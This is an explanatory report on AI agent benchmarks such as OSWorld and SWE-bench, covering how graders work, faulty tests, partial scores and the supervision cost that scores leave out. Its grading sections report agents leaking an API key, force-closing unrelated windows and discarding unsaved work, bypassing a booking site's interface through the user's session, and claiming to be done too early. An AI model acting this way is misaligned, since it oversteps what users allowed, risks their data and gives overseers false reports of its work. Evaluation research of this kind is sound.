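# Autonomous task completion in computer-use and coding benchmarks, and what it shows about the cost of human supervision

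## What the benchmarks run, and what human supervision consists of

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a mouse, a terminal or a code editor, over many steps. Companies sell agents that fill in forms, move records between applications and change software. Most of the public evidence about how well they work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a defined way of deciding whether the agent succeeded. The usual result is the percentage of tasks that an agent completed without human help. That percentage does not include the supervision cost, which someone who wants to put the agent to work also needs to know. The supervision cost is the human time and attention the work would still take, plus the harm from mistakes that people miss.

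### How a run works

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, which an agent carries out in a loop. The agent receives an instruction in plain language and a picture of the screen, sometimes with a text listing of the buttons and fields on it. It outputs an action, such as a click at the point (300, 540) or the key combination Ctrl+C. The computer carries out the action, the screen changes, and the agent receives a new picture. The agent observes only part of the computer's new state, so it can damage a file that is not on the screen and get no sign of it.

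A step is one turn of observing and acting, and it may contain several tool calls (single actions such as a click, a command or a file edit). A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final state of the computer. In OSWorld, a run ends when the agent outputs DONE, when it outputs FAIL to signal that the task is impossible (the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks), or when it uses up its step budget, the maximum number of steps the benchmark allows. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their experiments, while the top entries on the current leaderboard had 100.

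A model operates a computer through software called a scaffold or harness, which takes screenshots, passes them to the model, turns the model's output into mouse and keyboard events, and repeats the process. A better scaffold can raise a score considerably. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% on its own and at 81.5% inside a scaffold called Pointer Agent, which also lets it act by writing code. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a buyer who runs the same model in different software may get a different score.

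The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. In one OSWorld task, the agent must update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. After the run, the grader fetches the spreadsheet and compares it with a correct copy that the benchmark's builders made in advance. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) points out that computer-use graders often check only the end result.

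In real work there is no correct copy to compare against, because if there were, nobody would need the agent. Graders also take a long time to make. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours per task designing the evaluation, for tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark, because the same grader can be used on every agent tested, but not for a task that someone needs done only once.

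### The main kinds of benchmark

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu Linux and use everyday programs, including a browser, an email client, an office suite and an image editor. Most (268) involve a single application. When the benchmark came out, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best agent about 12%. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the research group that maintains the benchmark repaired faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed the result OSWorld-Verified. The best agents now score well above the original human figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes a near-perfect score as a sign only that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in a Linux environment.

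XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a much harder successor, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent works across desktop programs and 31 websites that the builders host themselves, including imitations of email, banking and team chat. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which are used to calculate two scores. As Epoch AI defines them, binary completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passed, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that passed.

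The tasks are realistic, but about 90% of them came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and their own trials of the software. Only a small fraction came from interviews with practitioners, which were expensive. Most of the tasks therefore represent professional work as a diligent outsider would reconstruct it.

Most coding benchmarks descend from SWE-bench, which a group based at Princeton released in 2023. Each task is based on a past repair to a real code repository, which contains a software project's files and their history. The agent gets the repository as it stood before the repair, along with the written report of the fault, and has to change the code. The grader then runs the project's automatic tests, including tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that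 software developers screened for fairness, and SWE-bench Pro uses longer repairs. According to Anthropic, FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the coding company Cognition, requires code that both passes tests and meets the standard of a well-kept production codebase.

Terminal benchmarks use a text window instead of a graphical screen. In Terminal-Bench, the agent types commands and reads the output to complete tasks such as building a program from its source code or repairing a server's configuration. Test scripts then inspect the machine. New versions come out quickly, and scores on one version do not apply to the next. R&D World (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists the same model at 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

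METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do the software tasks in its suite, which range from a few seconds to many hours. Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR reports each agent's time horizon, which is the human completion time at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

### An expense claim as an example of a long run

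One task in OSWorld 2.0 opens with the request "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system" (quoted by the benchmark-tracking site Steel.dev). ExpenseFlow imitates an old-fashioned company portal. Its reimbursement guideline is already open on the screen, and the agent has to find the account codes and the rules for uploading documents there.

The evidence is in several other places. Receipts and electronic tickets are in the email account, and travel charges in the bank account. The employee's personal details appear only in an expense report from an earlier trip. The instruction mentions none of these sources, so the agent has to work out that it needs them. It also has to extract the right amount from messy receipts and make the records agree.

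A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what the claim should contain, so the agent has to revisit decisions it has already made. An agent that read the inbox only at the start would file an outdated claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that nothing on the computer resolves, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting anything.

The benchmark uses another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the user who answers the agent's questions, and it answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task. Messages arrive midway in only 10 of the 108 tasks, and the benchmark labels only 6 as tests of whether the agent asks when it should. On those six, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports partial scores of 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.1% for GPT-5.5. Six tasks are too few to rank the two models, but one of the paper's main findings is that agents generally tend to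 guess instead of asking, which directly affects how closely a person would have to follow the work.

### The parts of supervision cost

Suppose an employee gives this claim to an agent as real work. The employee first spends time writing the instruction. A single sentence takes seconds to write but leaves the agent to find the bank charges and the old report. A fuller instruction that named them would probably improve the odds of success, but the employee would have to remember where everything is, which is a fair part of the work in a task like this.

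During the run, supervision makes three more demands on a person, one of which is approving actions. Many systems can pause before a consequential action, such as submitting the claim, until a person allows it. OpenAI says that when its safety checks pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding agent, the user may have to review the action before work continues. Each pause interrupts whatever the person was doing and takes time, because they have to read what the agent proposes.

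Another kind of supervision is watching, in which a person follows the screen or the log so they can step in. Watching takes as long as the run itself. In OpenAI's simulation of response times on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours, or 96 minutes, so someone who watched the whole run would save at most about 56 minutes, assuming the run succeeded and before counting any other supervision. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection.

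The third part of supervision is answering the agent's questions. OpenAI says that Astra, when it runs in Codex, can ask the user a question and keep doing work that does not depend on the answer. This shortens the agent's wait, but not the time an employee needs to find the answer, such as which of two receipts is the right one.

After the run, the employee reviews the expense claim by checking the finished form against the receipts, the bank charges and the late email, then repairs any errors. If the claim meets 26 of 27 checkpoints, the employee may need only a minute to correct one field, or may have to go back through the whole claim to find which field is wrong.

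The last part is the harm from errors that nobody catches. In separate safety checks on a subset of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, an agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing service, along with an API key, a secret code that gives programs access to an account. A reviewer who checked only whether the upload had worked would have approved it. This kind of harm appears late and often falls on someone other than the reviewer.

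The seven parts affect one another. An employee who skips the review saves time but accepts more harm from missed errors, and writing a longer instruction may leave fewer questions to answer. A low figure for any one part, such as the number of approvals, is therefore not evidence that the total is low.

A standard benchmark run has no supervisor, so it measures none of the seven. Researchers start the run, the agent works without anyone approving its actions or repairing its results, and the grader inspects the final state. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to a supervisor, but its answers take none of a person's time. Errors such as a deleted file or a mistaken payment do no lasting damage, because the agents work in virtual machines, simulated computers that the researchers can reset. OSWorld 2.0 reports the price of running the model, about $72 per task for Claude Opus 4.8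 in its best setting, but gives no matching figure for minutes of human supervision.

A completion score estimates how often a run would need repair. A score of 86% implies that about 14 runs in 100 fail on tasks like the benchmark's. The benchmark's grader identifies which runs failed, but an employer without a grader has to review all 100 or leave some failures in place.

### Scores in late 2026

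The table gives recent results for the benchmarks that report a percentage. Anthropic's newest figures come from its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The company launched that model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Agent | Score | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5, plain model | 86.0% of tasks | August 2026 | Yutori |
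| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a scaffold | 90.2% of tasks | July 2026 | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0, June release | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% binary, 54.8% partial | June 2026 | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| OSWorld 2.0, August release | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% binary, 66.9% partial | August 2026 or later | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld 2.0, August release with altered tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% binary, 77.9% partial | August 2026 or later | Steel.dev |
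| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% partial | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | September 2026 | OpenAI |

The top scores on OSWorld, the older desktop benchmark, leave little room for improvement. At the end of September, the best score on a tracker from Steel.dev (2026), which mixes official and self-reported results, was still 86.1%, by Qwen3.8-Max. Longer tasks separate agents much better and lower their scores sharply. Claude Opus 5 completes 83.4% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but it completed 31.4% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 when tested by Snorkel AI, which helped build that benchmark. The second figure is the relevant one for work like the expense claim.

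The 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 is a partial score, which counts checkpoints passed. It is easy to misread as comparable to the top OSWorld-Verified results. Anthropic's table gives no binary score for this model, which would count only finished tasks. The two scores can differ widely. The Claude Fable 5.1 run in the table passed 77.9% of its checkpoints on average but finished fewer than half of its tasks.

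## Deciding whether a task was completed

An agent usually ends a run by announcing that it has finished, but the announcement is weak evidence that it completed the task. *OSWORLD 2.0* classifies the behaviour of four models on all 108 tasks, using labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people then checked. A run counts as stopping too early if the agent left important work undone, left a doubt unresolved, or did not check its result well enough. GPT-5.5 stopped too early in 90 of its 108 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 86. A benchmark therefore needs a test of success that does not depend on the agent's own report. If that test is wrong, the completion score and any estimate of supervision based on it will also be wrong.

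### Scripts, hidden tests, checkpoints and judges

OSWorld's scripts compare the computer's final state with a target, which may be a saved file, a setting or certain elements on the web page where the agent ended up. The same final state always gets the same result, however the agent reached it. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this by hand, while an agent may write a few lines of Python. Both methods pass, and a user who just wants the cells filled has no reason to object to either. Epoch AI, which reviewed every task in OSWorld, estimates that about 15% need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended mouse work with code.

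Comparing the result with a target works for a spreadsheet that has one right set of values. A fault in a program can have many correct repairs, so SWE-bench runs the project's tests on the repaired code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two kinds of tests. Some fail before the repair and should pass after it. Others, called regression tests, pass beforehand and must still pass afterwards, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The agent sees none of the tests and succeeds only if all of them pass. The project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, and did not need to allow for every other reasonable way of making it.

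If a task that takes a person an hour and a half is graded only as pass or fail, an agent that misses the last step scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. OSWorld 2.0 therefore gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task. The checkpoints have different weights, and the grader checks the final state for all of them, in no fixed order.

For OSWorld 2.0, a coding agent drafted tests for these checkpoints from the scoring rubric, and two people then worked through the whole task to see whether it was solvable and whether the checkpoints covered the work. OSWorld 2.0 then ran several strong agents on the task to find ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked, and correct answers that lost credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the script checks only the waypoints, an agent could pass with a driving route. When OSWorld 2.0 could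 not specify the acceptable outputs, it tightened the instruction or dropped the task. The benchmark therefore leans towards work with a precisely defined result, and it is a weaker guide to work in which two competent people would produce different results.

Scripts cannot easily check whether an edited image looks right or whether an email suits the occasion. OSWorld 2.0 uses an AI model to judge such checkpoints, and asks it yes-or-no questions rather than for an overall score. Model judgments make up 11.53% of the benchmark's total score and at most half of the score on any one task.

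The builders tested four candidate judges on three saved states from each of 20 tasks and compared their verdicts with human annotators'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the annotators on 98.5% of checkpoints, and the other three models on 93.0% to 94.9%. Judges were more reliable on text than on images. Because judges decide only a small share of the score, wrong verdicts at Sonnet's error rate would move the average partial score by about 0.2 percentage points even if they all erred in the same direction. Binary completion is more sensitive to errors, because a single wrong verdict can mark a finished task as unfinished.

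Other benchmarks leave the whole decision to a judge. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, a model grades each piece of legal work against a list of expert-written criteria, with a median of 56 per task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company updated its grading software for this benchmark to display tracked changes in Word documents correctly. Lawyers normally use tracked changes to mark up contracts, so a judge that received them garbled would not have been grading the document as a lawyer would see it.

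### What a correct final state can hide

A grader that checks only the requested result will miss damage elsewhere. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes eight safety checks, which look for leaked credentials, excessive disk use, damaged documents, stray background processes and several ways of weakening the computer's security. Their results do not count towards the task score.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked an API key while finishing a machine-learning project and uploading it to GitLab. At step 36 it displayed a settings file containing credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant. Twenty steps later it opened a program with a key written into the code, but read it only to work out how the program ran. At step 391 it confirmed that the program was on GitLab and treated that as success. The run received the full score of 1.0, and only the safety check, which scanned the 11 uploaded files, caught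 the key. Another agent, mixing audio, saw that about 398 MB of disk space was left and downloaded 372 MB of files anyway. The disk filled up, which can crash a machine.

The checks detect only damage that someone foresaw. For example, the builders planted the fake key and then wrote a scan for it. A side effect that nobody thought of would not lower the score or appear in the safety report.

The final state also doesn't show how an agent reached it. In one task, the user wants a particular suite selected on a hotel-booking site and will enter the personal details afterwards. A moving pop-up and some unresponsive buttons got in GPT-5.5's way. It searched the website's code, found an internal address that opens the checkout, called it using the user's logged-in session, and typed the checkout page's address by hand. That run scored 1.0. In a slideshow task, the same model repeatedly force-closed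 every LibreOffice window on the computer. When the program offered to recover the files that had been open, the agent clicked "Discard" and confirmed. On a real desktop, this could have destroyed unsaved work in unrelated documents. The run still scored 0.75.

Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the builders counted 30 in which the agent extracted hidden application data and 72 in which it bypassed the visible interface. Most of Opus 4.7's bypasses involved changes to the system's environment. These counts don't measure harm, since the freedom to replace clicks with code also lets an agent fill in blank cells with Python. Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on what it accesses or changes, which the final state often doesn't show. A benchmark could also grade the agent's steps, but it would then mark down good solutions that its builders had not thought of, which is why benchmarks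 grade the final state.

### Faulty graders in the desktop benchmarks

Graders make mistakes even when they examine the right thing. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers classified every OSWorld task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. They estimated that about 10% of tasks had serious errors, a rate they consider normal for an AI benchmark.

Some scripts are too strict. In one task, the user asks for cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a time of 12 noon on both days, which the user never mentioned. Others are too lax. In another task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%. The script checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unusable 10% would pass. In a third task, the stored answer to a price calculation is wrong. It is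 24.93, but Epoch AI worked it out as 25.27.

About 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the checking script looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranged the page, every agent would fail the task however well it had searched, so scores can drop even when the agents haven't changed.

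Many OSWorld instructions are also ambiguous. One asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes are in groups. Epoch AI's reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. They reason that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% in the original study. An agent in an office could ask what was meant, but OSWorld provides nobody to ask, so a ten-second reply would have prevented some of the failures.

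These errors make the top of the leaderboard hard to interpret. The best agents fail 10% to 14% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, which is about the share that Epoch AI judged seriously faulty. XLANG Lab has kept repairing tasks, so fewer may be faulty now, but the repairs make it harder to compare scores over time. Between the overhaul of July 2025 and Epoch AI's review, the lab changed the instructions of another 10% of tasks, so part of any rise in scores over that period may come from changes to the benchmark.

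OSWorld 2.0 handles this better because it freezes each release and asks users to compare results only within one. Changes to the benchmark can still have a large effect on scores. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic measured over five runs. After fixes to the tasks and grading scripts, Anthropic retested the model with the same step budget and screen resolution and got 75.4%. That 4.8-point increase is larger than the 2.5-point lead that Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, had over Opus 5 on the repaired version.

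The grader in the June release made errors. One task asks for help with a student visa application. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the form. It lost points because the grader mishandled the way a correct answer was written. The behaviour labels in *OSWORLD 2.0* suggest that such cases were common. A mismatch between the task and what the environment or grader recorded plausibly contributed to a failure in 43 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs and 46 of GPT-5.5's. That label also covers expired logins and missing files, and a run can have several labels, but these counts are still hard to reconcile with a grader that is nearly always right.

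### Faulty tests in the coding benchmarks

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. It chose the ones that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

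Over-strict tests were the most common fault, affecting 35.5% of the audited problems. In one, the agent has to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description never requested. One such problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests check all three fixes although the description covers only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

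The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI selected for its audit. These were problems that models kept failing, so a high share of them had faulty tests. The roughly 82 faulty problems mean that at least about 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

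Some models still passed faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release history. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, which means those tasks were in its training data. A pass on such a problem is therefore partly evidence of memorization, which will not help with an employer's own code because that code will not be in the training data.

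OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit, done with Claude's help, of 100 randomly chosen problems from the benchmark. The main complaint was that the tests were too lenient. One problem asks for changes to forum software so that people can register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another involves a feature-switching tool whose "is not one of" operator was mistakenly coded to behave like "is one of". The tests contain the same mistake, so an agent that writes the operator correctly fails.

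OpenAI then carried out its own audit and reached much the same conclusion. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

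The auditors found tests that were too strict, tests that were too weak, and task descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. Engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The true share may well be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are much better for finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work.

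The leading score on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve has an interest in that result, but it is close to what OpenAI found after initially endorsing the benchmark.

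### Finished tasks and half-finished ones

Even with a perfect grader, benchmark designers must decide whether to count only finished tasks or also give credit for partial progress. Finished tasks score 100% by definition, so the average score on unfinished tasks is (*P* − *B*) / (1 − *B*), where *B* is the binary completion rate and *P* is the average partial score across all tasks, both as fractions. For Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, this is (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206), or 43%.

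| Agent and benchmark | Finished | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OSWorld 2.0, June release | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, OSWorld 2.0, altered August release | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.1% | 90.8% | 89% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got about equally far on the tasks they failed to finish. Nearly all of Opus 4.8's lead comes from finishing more tasks.

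The legal result shows how much the two measures can differ. Fable 5.1 met 89% of the criteria but left four tasks in five incomplete. Long checklists make such a gap likely. If an agent passed each of a task's 27 checkpoints 97.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish only about half its tasks. On a legal task of median length, which has 56 criteria, meeting 89% leaves roughly six unmet. A lawyer who received that document would not know which six, and would have to read all of it to find them.

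A partial score of 50% sometimes means that the user was saved half the work. In the visa application, Opus 4.7 had completed all nine questionnaires when it stopped to ask about the bank certificate. If the run had ended there, the user would still have needed a new certificate and a signature, but the hours of form-filling would have been done.

Other half-finished tasks are of little use. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Someone would have to notice the missing row, recover its contents and add the purchases. Agents that rebuilt a support bracket from an engineering drawing produced a plausible shape with incorrect geometry. A bracket that does not fit is useless, and someone would have to check it against the drawing to find the wrong dimension.

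Suppose a task takes a person 96 minutes, the median in OSWorld 2.0, and an agent passes half the checkpoints. If the remaining items are separate entries on a form, the person needs about 48 minutes to finish them, plus the time to find out which entries they are. If an early mistake affects everything that follows, the person may need the full 96 minutes to redo the task, plus the time to find this out. The partial score is the same in both cases. OSWorld 2.0 balances its checkpoint weights to make the score reflect progress through the task, and does not base them on repair time. Binary completion is cruder, but it measures how often the work would need no repair, which matters to a supervisor.

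### How grader errors change a score

If a grader's error rates are known, their effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 40% of them, and the grader passes 96% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones. The grader then passes 384 successful runs and 180 failed ones, so the measured success rate is 56.4%.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
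|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 384 | 16 | 400 |
| Bad runs | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| All runs | 564 | 436 | 1,000 |

The reported score is 56%, which is 16 points too high. Of the 564 passes, 180 (32%) are wrong. An employer who skipped the review of runs that passed would use nearly one bad result for every two good ones. The fail verdicts are much more reliable, since only 16 of the 436 were given to good runs.

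If the true success rate is *t*, and the grader passes a share *s* of successful runs and a share *f* of failed ones, the reported score is *R* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives *t* = (*R* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Here that is (0.564 − 0.30) / (0.96 − 0.30), or 0.40.

The same grader does more damage on hard tasks, where there are more bad runs for it to pass by mistake.

| True success rate | Reported score | Share of passes that are wrong |
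|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 74% |
| 40% | 56% | 32% |
| 80% | 83% | 7% |

The grader's errors seem nearly harmless when an agent completes 80% of tasks, but when it completes only 10%, three in four of the grader's passes are wrong. A grader that seemed good enough on short, easy tasks can therefore give very misleading results on long ones, where agents succeed less often.

Lenient graders also make agents look more alike. If a second agent truly succeeds in 60% of runs, its reported score is 70%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 13. This assumes that the grader errs at the same rates for both agents. An agent that has learned to pass the grader's checks without doing the task will have a higher *f*, and can score above the other agent while completing fewer tasks.

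A strict grader errs in the other direction, by rejecting good runs. If it passed 76% of good runs and 2% of bad ones, the agent that succeeds 40% of the time would score 32%. Fewer than 4% of the runs it passed would be bad, but about one in seven of the runs it failed would be good. Someone who used that grader at work would miss few errors but waste time redoing work that was already correct.

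Repeating the runs fixes neither problem, because a faulty test gives the same wrong verdict on the same kind of answer each time. The remedy is to check some passes and some failures by hand. In the example, someone who checked 100 of each would expect to find about 68 runs that completed the task among the passes and 4 among the failures. Weighting these rates by the shares of runs that passed and failed gives an estimated completion rate of 0.56 × 0.68 + 0.44 × 0.04, or 40%. With 100 checks, the 68% figure for the passes has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

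The person checking a run also has to decide what counts as a good one. For code, the standard may be higher than passing even a sound test. Software maintainers would reject many changes that pass, as the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates.

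## Counting steps, and what a step count leaves out

Many benchmarks report how many steps an agent took as well as how many tasks it completed. A step count can indicate how much a supervisor would have to watch or check, but only if the report defines a step. The best agent on OSWorld 2.0 took about 100 steps per task by one definition and nearly 500 by another.

### What one step contains

In OSWorld 2.0, a step is one turn of observing and acting. *OSWORLD 2.0* tested the Claude Opus models under two rules. Under the first, the agent could send only one tool call per step. Under the second, called batching, it could send several before it got a new screenshot, such as a click on a field, the text to type there and the Enter key. GPT-5.5 always batched. The table gives the paper's averages per task, with a budget of 500 steps and each model at its highest reasoning setting.

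| Agent | Calls allowed per step | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens | Cost | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 103 | 481.8 | 224,000 | $72.4 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 190.5 | 190.5 | 259,500 | $76.1 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 160.7 | 597.1 | 150,000 | $33.6 | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 318.4 | 318.4 | 150,500 | $35.8 | 13.9% |
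| GPT-5.5 | several | 95.2 | 149.8 | 37,100 | $25.5 | 13.0% |

Batching cut Opus 4.8's steps by almost half but multiplied its tool calls by two and a half, so its runs became shorter by one measure and longer by the other. The cost hardly changed, and the model finished about two more tasks out of 108.

GPT-5.5 took nearly as many steps as the batched Opus 4.8 but made less than a third as many tool calls. Those tool-call counts are not a fair comparison of how much work each model did, because the Claude models act through Anthropic's own computer-use tool, while GPT-5.5 sends Python code that controls the mouse and keyboard, and one piece of code can contain many actions. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agents' speed and cost, limited Kimi K3, which also acts through code, to one tool call at a time. At its high reasoning setting, Kimi K3 averaged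 8.9 steps and 113.6 individual actions per task on the original OSWorld.

Aggarwal and colleagues define a step as one request containing keyboard, mouse or wait actions. Typing a whole paragraph counts as one action, and so does waiting for a page to load. Waits made up 13.9% of all actions in the behaviour analysis in *OSWORLD 2.0*, about half as many as clicks.

A model's response is a different unit from a step or an action. Muse Spark 1.1 at its highest setting averaged 26 responses, 70 steps and 146 actions per OSWorld task. Even careful papers mix these units. Aggarwal and colleagues write in one place that Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 56.0 steps at low reasoning effort, but 56.0 is its number of responses. By their own definition, it took 39.5 steps. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that leading agents average more than 300 steps, which matches Opus 4.7 with single actions, but the best-scoring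 agent took 103.

The clearest evidence that steps and activity can move in opposite directions comes from a controlled test of GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues first let the model batch its actions, then forced it to look at a new screenshot after every action. It scored 91.6% both times. Without batching, its steps rose from 7.1 to 16.5 per task, while its actions fell from 19.9 to 16.5. Despite the fewer actions, each task took 183 seconds instead of 127.

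### Tokens, money and minutes

Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 with batching wrote about 2,200 tokens per step and GPT-5.5 about 390, so their output differed about sixfold even though their step counts were similar. Output is also a poor guide to cost. Opus 4.7 wrote four times as much as GPT-5.5 but cost only a third more. Prices per token differ between models, and output figures leave out what the model reads, including screenshots.

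The number of tokens sent to the model can grow much faster than the number of steps. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. At every step, both agents send the model a record of all the earlier steps. If each step adds *k* tokens to that record, a run of *n* steps sends about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 1,275*k* for 50 steps and 5,050*k* for 100, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens sent. In the timed runs, late steps took up to three times as long as early ones. Some scaffolds avoid much of this growth by discarding old screenshots. The one for Kimi K3 keeps only the current screenshot and two earlier ones, and shortens older turns to text.

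Runs with similar step counts can also take very different amounts of time. Agent S2 and GTA1 both set up a user account with access to a single folder, in 50 and 54 steps. Agent S2 needed more than 40 minutes and GTA1 almost twice that, because GTA1 requests at least four candidate plans at every step and then makes another model call to choose among them. Current agents are much faster (Astra averages about 90 seconds per OSWorld task at its low reasoning setting), but step counts still predict time badly. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort through OpenAI's Codex software instead of a direct connection, its steps fell from 10.1 to 7.2 per task while its time rose from 74 to 145 seconds.

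They also ran newer models on 52 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Three of the results show that little else can be inferred from the step count.

| Agent and reasoning setting | Steps | Actions | Minutes | Cost | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 51 | 149 | 15 | $7.39 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 147 | 316 | 23 | $10.01 | 52.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, medium | 150 | 832 | 38 | $0.59 | 32.3% |

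Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 took nearly the same number of steps, but Muse Spark performed more than twice as many actions, took 15 minutes longer, and cost about a seventeenth as much. Their scores are partial scores on a subset of the tasks, so they can't be compared with the 20.6% of tasks that Opus 4.8 finished.

The June costs per task include failed tasks. Dividing them by the share of tasks finished gives about $350 per finished task for Opus 4.8 with batching, $185 for Opus 4.7 with batching and $196 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 with batching finished the most tasks but was also the most expensive per finished task. These figures exclude the cost of having people check which tasks were finished.

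### Steps a task needs and steps an agent takes

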